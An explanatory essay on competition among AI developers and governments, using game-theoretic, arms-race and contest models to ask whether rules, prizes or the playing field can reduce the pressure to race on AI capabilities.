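# Competition in AI development and whether changing the rules changes the pressure to race

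## What makes a contest a race

On 30 November 2026, the heads of two companies competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence asked for limits on that competition. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, outlined legislation with speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers show adequate safeguards before they pass capability thresholds. Either company could slow down on its own, and both have, a little. But a company that slows down alone expects its rivals to gain on it, so both ask for limits that bind everyone. States have reasoned the same way about warships, and firms about patents. It is unclear how much of the pressure to race comes from competition itself and how much comes from the particular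 rules, rewards and rivals, which people can change.

Few companies lead the field. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, counts four top American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story on WPXI. Two governments stand behind the companies. Donald Trump answered the first calls for a slowdown, in September, with "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described them as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Both responses appear in Alberto's newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

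These competitors want different things. The companies want customers, researchers and investors' money. Martin pointed out in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell the week their leaders talked about slowing down. Governments care more about their military and economic strength relative to each other, which a company's share price measures poorly, if at all.

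### Pressure and conduct

The *pressure to race* is the private gain that a competitor gets from going a little faster, given what its rivals do. Racing is conduct, and a company can be under pressure to race without doing so. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". The pressure remained during the pause, because OpenAI was giving up the gain it would have got from continuing. Anthropic's prospectus similarly warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which attacks the company. A company could also race when it has nothing to gain, because it wrongly believes that a rival is about to overtake it.

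Someone who wants to weaken the pressure to race can change the rules, the playing field or the prize. A *rule* is any limit, duty, price or reward that applies to competitors' conduct, whether it comes from a law, a treaty or a promise. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wants Congress to impose one such rule, which would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The *playing field* is how many competitors there are, how far apart they are, what money and chips they have, and what they know about each other. Export controls on chips change the playing field. The *prize* is what a competitor gains by finishing ahead rather than behind. Even in a large market, the prize is small if the runner-up can sell nearly as much as the winner.

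The categories overlap a little. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asked every leading company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. This is a rule because it imposes a duty, but it also changes the playing field because companies would learn whether their rivals are keeping their word.

### One payoff, two games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Much of the argument about races relies on two of its simplest models. Suppose companies A and B each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back or to race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's number first.

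| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same numbers, so both race and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation around 1950. Another mathematician added the story about prisoners to make the game easier to explain. In it, each prisoner confesses for the same reason that A races.

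A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. If both companies hold back, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing. If only one races, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by joining in. If both race, a company that stops drops from 1 to 0. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium in the table. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, and both companies would prefer mutual restraint to this one.

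Now cut the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 2 and leave everything else alone.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B races, A still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races. If B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it holds back as well. Before the change, racing was the best reply in both cases. The table now has two equilibria, one in which both companies hold back and one in which both race, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one they will reach.

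The *stag hunt* is named after a story in Rousseau that the political scientist Robert Jervis applied to arms in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he eats something he likes less and the others go hungry. None of the hunters wants to cheat, and one leaves his post only because he suspects that somebody else will.

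If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 1 + 4*p*, which is more than 3*p* however much A trusts B.

The tables also show the pressure to race, which, with only two speeds to choose from, is the number of points A gains by switching from holding back to racing. Against a rival that holds back, A gains 2 points in the prisoner's dilemma but loses 1 in the stag hunt, so the cut made the pressure negative. Against a rival that races, A gains 1 point in both games, so the cut left the pressure unchanged.

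A smaller cut in the lone racer's payoff, from 5 to 3.5, reduces the pressure to race against a restrained rival from 2 points to half a point, but both companies still race. Anyone who judged the reform only by the companies' conduct would conclude that it had done nothing, even though a slightly larger cut would have made mutual restraint possible.

Jervis lists other payoffs that matter, and he thinks states are driven most by the fear of being exploited, which here means getting the lone restrainer's 0. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to take the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. If that 0 rises to 0.5 in the stag hunt, restraint becomes worthwhile for A once it sees a one-in-three chance that B will also show restraint, rather than one in two. So a measure that reduces the loss to whoever slows down alone can help even if it doesn't lower the payoff for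 whoever speeds up.

People also misdescribe the game they are in. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and he favoured building. He never considered that neither might build. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, classifies AI capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. Some scholars cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead see a problem of trust, closer to the stag hunt.

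### Arms races, patent races and contests

One choice between two speeds is too crude for many purposes, and researchers have three richer families of models to draw on.

In an *arms race* each side reacts to the other's stock of weapons. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, developed the classic model between the world wars. Let *x* and *y* be the two stocks. Side one changes its stock at the rate *ky* − *ax* + *g*, where *k* is how strongly it reacts to the other side, *a* is how much its own arms burden it, and *g* is a standing grievance. Side two follows the same rule with *x* and *y* swapped. If *k* is smaller than *a*, both stocks settle at *g*/(*a* − *k*). With *a* and *g* at 1, a *k* of 0.5 gives a stock of 2, a *k* of 0.9 gives 10, and a *k* of 1 or more makes the stocks grow without limit. Neither side needs to want a fight for this to happen. Britain needed a navy to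 protect its shipping, as Jervis notes, and that navy threatened anyone with a coast or colonies. Richardson's equations describe how each side reacts, not what it gains, so they contain no pressure in the sense defined above. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds pressure by assuming that each side's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under that formula, another unit of capability is worth the same to a side whatever its rival has, so the pressure never falls.

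In a *patent race*, the first firm to make a discovery takes the reward. In economists' models from around 1980, each firm decides how much to spend, and spending more improves its chance of making the discovery soon. Moving faster brings the reward sooner, which would matter even to a firm with no rivals, and also makes a rival less likely to get it. In later models, firms can watch each other's progress, so one may overtake another or give up after falling behind. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces this work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the idea to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental task people can. The first company to deploy it gets a share 1 − *S* of its value and the follower gets *S*. According to the paper, *S* will probably be close to zero. The prize for being first is the difference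 between the two shares, which is the whole value if *S* is zero but only a fifth of it if the follower gets 40 percent and the leader 60.

In economics, a *contest* is a competition in which effort gives a competitor only a chance of winning the prize. Under the standard formula, which Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980, that chance equals the competitor's share of the total effort, so if A spends 30 and B spends 10, A wins three times out of four. In equilibrium, two equal competitors each spend 25 on a prize worth 100. Together they spend half the prize's value, but each has the same even chance of winning as if both had spent 1. If the prize is halved, each spends 12.5.

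### Shared hazard

It isn't yet obvious why a race would be bad for outsiders, or even for the racers. OpenAI says competition "drives progress", and two companies that both hurry may both do well. In any one round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 points each and two safe players get 1 each. Unsafe play is always the best reply, but it is also better for the pair, so there is no dilemma. A dilemma appears once unsafe play carries a risk of losing everything. Over a whole game, two safe players collect 59 points for every 68 that two unsafe players would collect without a disaster, so the pair does better on average by playing safe when the risk from unsafe play exceeds 9 in 68, about 13 percent.

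In that experiment each player bears its own risk. Most models of AI races add a *shared hazard*, a risk of disaster that one competitor's speed creates and all competitors bear. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, two firms choose their speeds while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's system is ahead of safety research, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens. When a firm chooses its speed, it counts its own expected loss but leaves out the expected loss to its rival and everyone else, which is called the *hazard externality*.

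Whether a shared danger makes competitors careful depends on what each expects the others to do, as the prisoner's dilemma above can show. Suppose that racing, by one company or both, lowers each company's payoff by 3 points, the expected harm from a disaster. The lone racer's payoff falls from 5 to 2, two racers get −2 each, and a company that holds back alone gets −3. The game is now a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma. A company does better to hold back if its rival does, 3 to 2, but still does better to race if its rival races, −2 to −3, because the disaster is equally likely either way and racing keeps it from falling behind.

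That result depends on the danger being the same with one racer as with two. If each racer instead adds 1.5 points of danger, the lone racer gets 3.5, the company that holds back alone gets −1.5, and two racers again get −2 each. Each company then wants to race only if the other holds back. Game theorists call this game Chicken, and its problem is that both companies may wait for the other to give way.

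Time also matters. Fudenberg and Koh let firms watch each other and change speed at any moment. They look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on how far the two firms and safety have progressed. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. In a middle range, both racing and *pacing* are equilibria. Pacing means deliberately holding AI capabilities to a speed that safety work and institutions can match. When the hazard is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, which could never happen in the table with the fixed loss of 3 points. A firm that pauses can rely on its rival wanting to avoid disaster too.

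People who agree on this arithmetic hold broadly four views about AI. Some think the gain from being ahead is so large that competitors will keep pursuing it under any rules. Others think rules can remove that gain by changing the reward for speed, as the cut from 5 to 2 did. A third group doubts that AI development is the kind of race assumed here, because being first may be worth less than the racers believe, or because the shared danger makes restraint the best response when others show restraint. A fourth group, including Amodei, thinks competition can itself reward safety, in a "Race to the Top" where careful companies win over recruits and customers and the rest have to copy them.

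## The view that the pressure outlasts the rules

Some people expect competitors to keep racing under any rules, though in different ways, because most rules leave in place a prize and a rival who may take it. Suppose a law caps the size of the models that companies may train. Each company still wants to finish first, so it tries to get ahead with better data or training methods, and it suspects its rivals of secretly training bigger models.

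People who hold this view disagree sharply about what to do. Some investors and writers on security conclude that someone will win the race and that it should be the United States. Others conclude that all the competitors are trapped in the race and none can leave it on its own.

### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the most detailed case for winning the race in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. To show what a technological lead can do, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and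 that a few months might be enough if AI systems speed up their own development.

He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because the belief that would lead governments to sign one would also make cheating more attractive. In his view, neither Washington nor Beijing will take the danger seriously until it believes that AI could be enormously powerful, and a government that believes this will also believe that falling a few months behind could be permanent. He contrasts this with the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads and a secret crash programme would have gained neither side much. He argues that an agreement that sets limits near zero, or one made during rapid technical change, is unstable because a small violation could overturn the balance.

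If arms control was stable in the 1980s because cheating gained little, then rules can work, and Aschenbrenner's real claim is that with superintelligence the prize for cheating will be too large. He wants rules too, once the United States is clearly going to win. At that point it should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on the spread of the technology. Until then he would relieve the pressure by widening the American lead. With a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe, whereas with a two-month lead he expects it to race "no holds barred". The effect of a wide American lead on China is less clear, and Aschenbrenner himself thinks that whoever is behind will have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres before the gap becomes permanent.

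Marc Andreessen, an investor and co-founder of the firm Andreessen Horowitz, reaches the same conclusion but worries much less about the race. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he wrote, "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wants companies large and small to build aggressively without government interference. He also thinks a machine is no more likely than a toaster to decide to kill people, and his case depends heavily on that opinion. If racing creates no shared hazard, there is no dilemma for a rule to solve, because both racers may do well, as two unsafe players do in the experiment above when no disaster strikes. Aschenbrenner accepts the hazard, so he thinks even the winner of a close race might regret it.

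Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner, argues that restricting AI amounts to restricting mathematics, and that knowledge spreads despite such restrictions. Peter Diamandis, who interviewed him in February 2026, reports his example in Metatrends' *The Future Cannot Be Paused*. When the United States tried to restrict nuclear physics in the 1940s, the Soviet Union got the bomb anyway, including the exact trigger mechanism. In *Ben Horowitz on the Next Technology Era*, a conversation published that May, Horowitz and Ulevitch (2026) added that American influence in the world depends on keeping the technological lead.

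The Soviet bomb is good evidence against relying on secrecy, but weaker evidence against agreed limits, which don't depend on keeping the other side ignorant. In the 1980s the Soviet Union already knew how to build nuclear weapons, and it still agreed to cuts. Aschenbrenner draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. In his account, the United States got ahead, used its lead to set up a non-proliferation regime, and so found the only path that has been shown to work.

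### The trap

The pessimists take their vocabulary from the blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). The essay describes a *multipolar trap*, in which anyone can get ahead by sacrificing something else of value. Those who refuse fall behind, and in the end everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead. Alexander calls whatever drives this process Moloch, after a god to whom people in the Bible sacrificed their children. Sean Goedecke, who writes about software, counts the essay among the most influential pieces of this century for AI researchers.

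One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the combined waste wipes out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If all the farms use one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste and earns $999, while everyone else drops to $699. The pressure on him to switch it off is the $299 a month he gains, which is the same however many of his neighbours have already switched theirs off.

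The farmers can escape this only by acting together. If an inspector fines every unfiltered farm $300 a month, the $299 gain from switching off a filter becomes a $1 loss, so the farmers keep their filters on. Alexander doesn't deny this. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* reproduces his description of politics as a trade-off between "discoordination and tyranny". A central authority can end the traps, but it risks producing a tyrant like Stalin.

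Alexander's deeper difficulty is that a country that suppresses competition at home must still compete with countries that do not, and he expects it to lose. He ends up hoping for a "Gardener", something powerful enough to stand above every competitor and look after human values.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among around five companies and the other between two superpowers. American law could enforce rules on the American companies, but no equivalent authority oversees the two governments.

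Nintil's *Slaying Alexander’s Moloch* is more optimistic, arguing that the traps weaken if people are 95 percent selfish rather than 100. That would not be enough in the lake example. If 95 percent selfish means counting a neighbour's dollar as five cents, the farmer counts the others' $999 loss as about $50, well short of the $299 he gains. He would have to count each of their dollars as 30 cents for their loss to outweigh his gain.

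In September 2026, Martin saw a milder pessimism in the AI industry, a "collective fatalism" which holds that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. A person who believes this sees no point in an indefinite pause but can still favour pacing, because the belief leaves open when the technology will arrive.

### A treaty that both sides undo

Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race model gives the clearest picture of how a rule can fail. The version described earlier had two identical sides. In general they differ:

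d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two stocks grow. Side one still has reaction *k*, burden *a* and grievance *g*, and side two now has its own values for these, *l*, *b* and *h*. A negative grievance would mean goodwill.

The stocks stop changing when both rates are zero, which happens at *x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*ah* + *lg*)/(*ab* − *kl*). Whether they settle there depends on how each side's reaction affects the other's. If side two adds one unit, side one's resting level rises by *k*/*a*. Side two then raises its own by *l*/*b* for each unit of that increase, so its original unit leads it to add another *kl*/(*ab*) of a unit. When *ab* > *kl*, each round of additions is smaller than the last and the stocks settle. When *ab* < *kl*, each round is larger, and with grievances on both sides the stocks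 grow without limit.

If *k* = *l* = 1, *a* = *b* = 2 and *g* = *h* = 1, then *ab* is 4 and *kl* is 1, so the race is stable, and both sides settle at (2 + 1)/3 = 1. If a treaty then makes each side scrap half its arms, *x* and *y* fall to 0.5 but the coefficients stay the same, so both sides start building again, each at the rate 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 0.5. If the coefficients are yearly rates, the two sides make up half of the shortfall in about eight months and 95 percent of it in three years.

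To last, a treaty has to change the coefficients (the reactions, the burdens or the grievances), because cutting the stocks is not enough. If both grievances fall by half, the stocks settle at 0.5. They also settle there if arms become more burdensome and *a* and *b* rise from 2 to 3. If only side one stops reacting, so that *k* is zero, it settles at 0.5 and side two falls to 0.75, even though side two's own coefficients are unchanged.

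An exception arises when two sides react strongly to each other but bear each other goodwill. Let *k* = *l* = 2, *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = −1. The stocks balance at 1 again, but the balance is unstable. If both start slightly above 1, they grow without limit, and if both start slightly below, they fall to zero. A treaty that halves both stocks when they are slightly above 1 therefore leads the two sides to disarm, even though the coefficients stay the same. This resembles the stag hunt, in which each side races only because it expects the other to.

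Richardson's equations also leave out any penalty for rebuilding. Modeling a standing cap, like those in naval and missile treaties, would require another term for the penalty for breaking it. The worked example is therefore evidence against one-off cuts, but it has little bearing on limits backed by inspections.

### A race in which teams give up safety

In Richardson's model, the two sides react to each other without wanting to win anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race for a prize, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

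Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0, no precautions, and 1, complete safety. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. A team can make up for low capability by taking fewer precautions. The larger µ is, the more capability matters and the less a team gains from reducing safety.

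The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind whose AI works, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Aschenbrenner and Andreessen in effect argue that *e* is high when they describe a world in which China has won.

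Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them have chosen the same *s*, and one considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *se*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut costs it ε/*n* in extra danger. The pressure to race, per unit of safety given up, is therefore

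*se*/µ − 1/*n*.

Teams cut safety until this is zero, which happens at *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, they never start cutting.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but nobody else's. In equilibrium it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or full safety if that exceeds 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they seldom win, and so seldom face the danger they have added, but still want the extra chance of winning. The most capable team always wins, so the risk is high only when even that team is weak.

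If every capability is public, the most capable team wins again, and its safety depends only on its lead Δ over the runner-up. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it takes 30 percent of the possible precautions. At this level of safety, the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own safety to catch up, because the extra danger outweighs the chance of winning. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a long lead allows for more safety.

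The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between two teams cuts the risk nearly in half when they have information. Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case, most of all when the teams have no information, because each team is then less likely to win and has less to lose from cutting safety.

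Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams were always safest when they knew nothing about their own or each other's strength. Two teams that know neither are perfectly safe in this case. Once teams know their own strength, a weaker one has a reason to take risks, and once they also know each other's, a leader with a close rival has to match the rival's risks.

Other results hold only for some of the model's parameter values. When enmity is 0.5 and µ is 5, the risk under private information is 3 percent with two teams but about 1.3 percent with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. When enmity and µ are both 0.5, the risk with two teams is 78 percent under private information and 67 percent under public information. Later models further revise the findings on the number of teams and on information.

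These percentages are not forecasts, because they come from a model in which teams choose their safety level once, cannot drop out of the race, and lose nothing by taking precautions except points in the race.

### What a rule would have to reach

Armstrong and colleagues put no rule into their model, so it cannot show that rules fail, but one is easy to add. Without a rule, the five teams with no information settle at a safety level of 0.4 and run a 60 percent risk of disaster. If a law required a level of 0.8 and everyone obeyed, the risk would fall to 20 percent. But the pressure, which is zero at 0.4, would rise to 0.8/2 − 1/5 = 0.2, and at full safety it would be 0.3. A win is worth more when the teams are more careful, so each team gains more by cheating. This clearly illustrates the view that the pressure outlasts the rules, because the law would make the teams act more safely but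 give them a stronger reason to cut corners than they had without it.

A different rule removes the pressure. If the law guarantees the losers enough of the benefits to lower *e* from 1 to 0.4, the pressure at full safety is 0.4/2 − 1/5, which is zero, and every team chooses full safety voluntarily. Merging the five teams into two has the same effect with *e* still at 1. Armstrong and colleagues recommend measures of both kinds, including shared technology and joint projects. In their model, the pressure comes from enmity, the number of teams, the return on risk-taking and what the teams know, and a rule could in principle change most of these. The view that the pressure outlasts the rules is true of rules that change none of the four.

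People who hold this view can reply that real rules almost never change these factors. Armstrong and colleagues concede part of this, since they think that the technology largely fixes µ and that anyone has only limited power to control what teams know. Enmity between governments is even harder for a legislature to change, especially when the legislature has no authority over China.

American policy in 2026 gives the reply some support. Ferguson recounts that in May Donald Trump postponed an executive order that would have set up a voluntary review of advanced models, because he didn't want anything to "get in the way" of the lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June, also voluntary, asks some companies to submit powerful models to the government 30 days before release. A company that complies loses a little time but still wants to win as much as it did before.

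The people who say that rules can't change the pressure to race have also worked to block those rules. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised more than $125 million in a year, Ferguson reports, and argued that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*, reports Andreessen saying that his conversations with policymakers "go very differently" once China comes up. When such campaigns succeed, the absence of strong rules is poor evidence that strong rules wouldn't change the pressure.

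Older industries offer some counterexamples. Ferguson notes that Underwriters Laboratories began certifying product safety in the 1890s, and its standards found their way into building codes, insurance requirements and retailers' policies. Manufacturers that skipped the precautions then had trouble selling their products. But no foreign power was about to win that market for good, and Ferguson thinks the AI companies will behave better only if the superpowers' race also cools. He proposes a détente built on AI arms control, which he expects to ease the competition between companies. In the model's terms, he is proposing to lower *e*. He argues for this mainly by analogy with the early 1960s, so it remains a conjecture.

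*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and holds that describing AI as a national contest helps to create one. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that states failed to remove the great threats of the twentieth century because they treated them as matters of national defence rather than of humanity's survival. In Richardson's equations, claims such as "the United States must win" would raise the grievances or make each side react more strongly. Aschenbrenner, however, expects Beijing to join the race whatever Americans say, once it sees AI revenues surge and companies build trillion-dollar data centres.

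## The view that rules can remove the pressure by changing what speed earns

In 1969, shortly after the Boston ice hockey player Teddy Green suffered a brain injury from a stick, *Newsweek* looked into why players did not wear helmets. One player said he knew it was foolish not to wear one, but he didn't because the other players didn't. If the league made everyone wear a helmet, he added, "nobody would mind". The economist Thomas Schelling used the story to introduce a study of choices that affect other people, *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973).

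According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots, but the column cites no ballot, and Schelling reports none. The evidence that players wanted the rule is therefore one man's remark, though the magazine thought he spoke for many. The column's explanation of why players might want the rule doesn't depend on a vote. A bareheaded player may see and hear a little better, which improves his team's chance of winning. Once everyone plays bareheaded, the teams are level again and all the players face more injuries. The same can happen wherever people's rewards depend on how well they do relative to others.

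A helmet rule removes only some of the reasons for going bareheaded. Some hockey players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, others feared ridicule, and the Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. The rule removes the fear of ridicule because, as Schelling points out, nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the helmet his league requires. But a hockey player who could take his helmet off unnoticed would still see and hear better than his opponents. The rule works because a referee can see who isn't wearing a helmet, and a secret AI training run would be harder for an inspector to detect.

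Schelling also asks how many people must cooperate before they do better than they would if nobody did. When shipowners share the cost of a lighthouse, a certain number of contributors is enough, however many others use the light for free. But whalers who limit their catch gain nothing if enough outsiders hunt freely, however many whalers show restraint. AI companies that agree to slow down are in the whalers' position if companies outside the agreement can take their customers and create the shared hazard anyway. The temptation to leave can also grow as others join, since a whaler who breaks the limit catches more when everyone else keeps to it.

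People who think rules can remove the pressure to race argue that AI companies are like the hockey players, and that lawmakers can change how much a company gains when it gives up safety for speed.

### Payoffs that a law can alter

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make this argument in detail in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They note that drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet a race to the bottom on safety is not the norm in that industry. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers penalize drug companies for their failures, so cutting corners costs more than it earns.

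They describe the choice between safety and speed with a table like the prisoner's dilemma above. Whether a company holds back depends on how far it trusts its rival to do the same, and on its payoff in each of four cases: both hold back, only it does, only its rival does, or both race. Fines and lawsuits lower the payoffs from racing. Customers who pay more for safe products raise the payoffs from restraint. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete on everything else.

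Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above a regulator fines each company 2.5 points for racing. A lone racer now gets 2.5 instead of 5, and two racers get −1.5 each instead of 1. Company A loses half a point by racing against a rival that holds back and 1.5 points by racing against one that races, so it holds back whatever it expects its rival to do. A reward of 2.5 points for holding back would have the same effect, and so would a fine of 1 point combined with a reward of 1.5.

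A weaker fine can leave a different problem, which is again the game of Chicken. If the regulator fines racers 1.5 points, a lone racer still gets 3.5, more than the 3 it would get by holding back, but two racers lose half a point each.

Askell and colleagues doubt that existing law imposes a large enough penalty. Courts can't collect more from a company than it owns. If racing creates a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $100 billion. But a company worth $1 trillion can expect to lose only $10 billion. Customers and regulators also find it hard to tell how safe an AI system is. And a company that dislikes one country's rules may move to another.

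An industry can try to impose penalties on itself. Askell and colleagues compare the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose members accept inspections. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can punish companies. The comparison covers only two schemes, but it suggests that a promise changes payoffs more when somebody outside the industry can penalise companies for breaking it.

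### Sharing the prize and raising the cost

Rules can change what speed earns by imposing fines or by making the prize smaller. The standard contest model, in which a competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, shows how the two differ.

Let a company spend *x* while its rivals together spend *Y* on a prize worth *V*. Its expected gain is *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. One more unit of effort changes this by

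*VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² − 1,

which is the pressure to race in this model. If *n* equal competitors each spend *x*, then *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x* and the pressure becomes *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) − 1. It falls as *x* rises and reaches zero at

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

Two competitors therefore spend *V*/4 each, which gives the earlier figure of 25 for a prize of 100. Four competitors for that prize would spend 18.75 each, or 75 in total.

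If the two companies share half the prize in advance, each receives 25 whatever happens, and they compete for the remaining 50. Each then spends 50/4, or 12.5, so the race slows by half. Doubling the cost of each unit of effort also slows the race by half. A company now adds effort until another unit would bring in only 2, which again happens at 12.5 units. But each unit costs twice as much, so the company still spends 25. A cap of 12.5 units would produce the same effort but affect the pressure differently.

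| Rule for two companies, prize of 100 | Effort each | Spending each | Expected net gain each | Pressure at that effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Half the prize shared in advance | 12.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Cost of effort doubled | 12.5 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Effort capped at 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 1 |

Under the cap, another unit of effort costs 1 and brings in 2, so each company would like to cheat. If the companies share the prize, neither has a reason to go beyond 12.5 units, and nobody needs to measure effort. Doubling the cost of effort also removes the reason to go faster, but it leaves the companies no better off, so they are less likely to support it. If the higher cost comes from a tax, the government at least collects the money, whereas money lost to delays or paperwork is wasted.

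Sharing the prize has its own problem, because each company would rather the other did the sharing. Suppose that instead of dividing half the prize in advance, each company can pledge to pay the other 25 if it wins. If both pledge, the winner ends up with 75 and the loser with 25, so they are again competing over a difference of 50. If only A pledges, each company is competing over a difference of 75, since A gets 75 or nothing and B gets 100 or 25. Each then spends 18.75. The expected net gains, with A's first, are:

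| | B pledges | B does not pledge |
|---|---|---|
| A pledges | 37.5, 37.5 | 18.75, 43.75 |
| A does not pledge | 43.75, 18.75 | 25, 25 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so neither company pledges. A contract can solve the problem if it takes effect only when both have signed. A company that signs alone then still gets 25, and one whose rival also signs gets 37.5, so signing never makes a company worse off.

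### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out the best-known proposal for sharing AI profits. The clause is a promise by an AI company, made long before it has any serious prospect of enormous profits, to give away part of them for the common good if they come. The company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of the world's annual output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, 20 percent on those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

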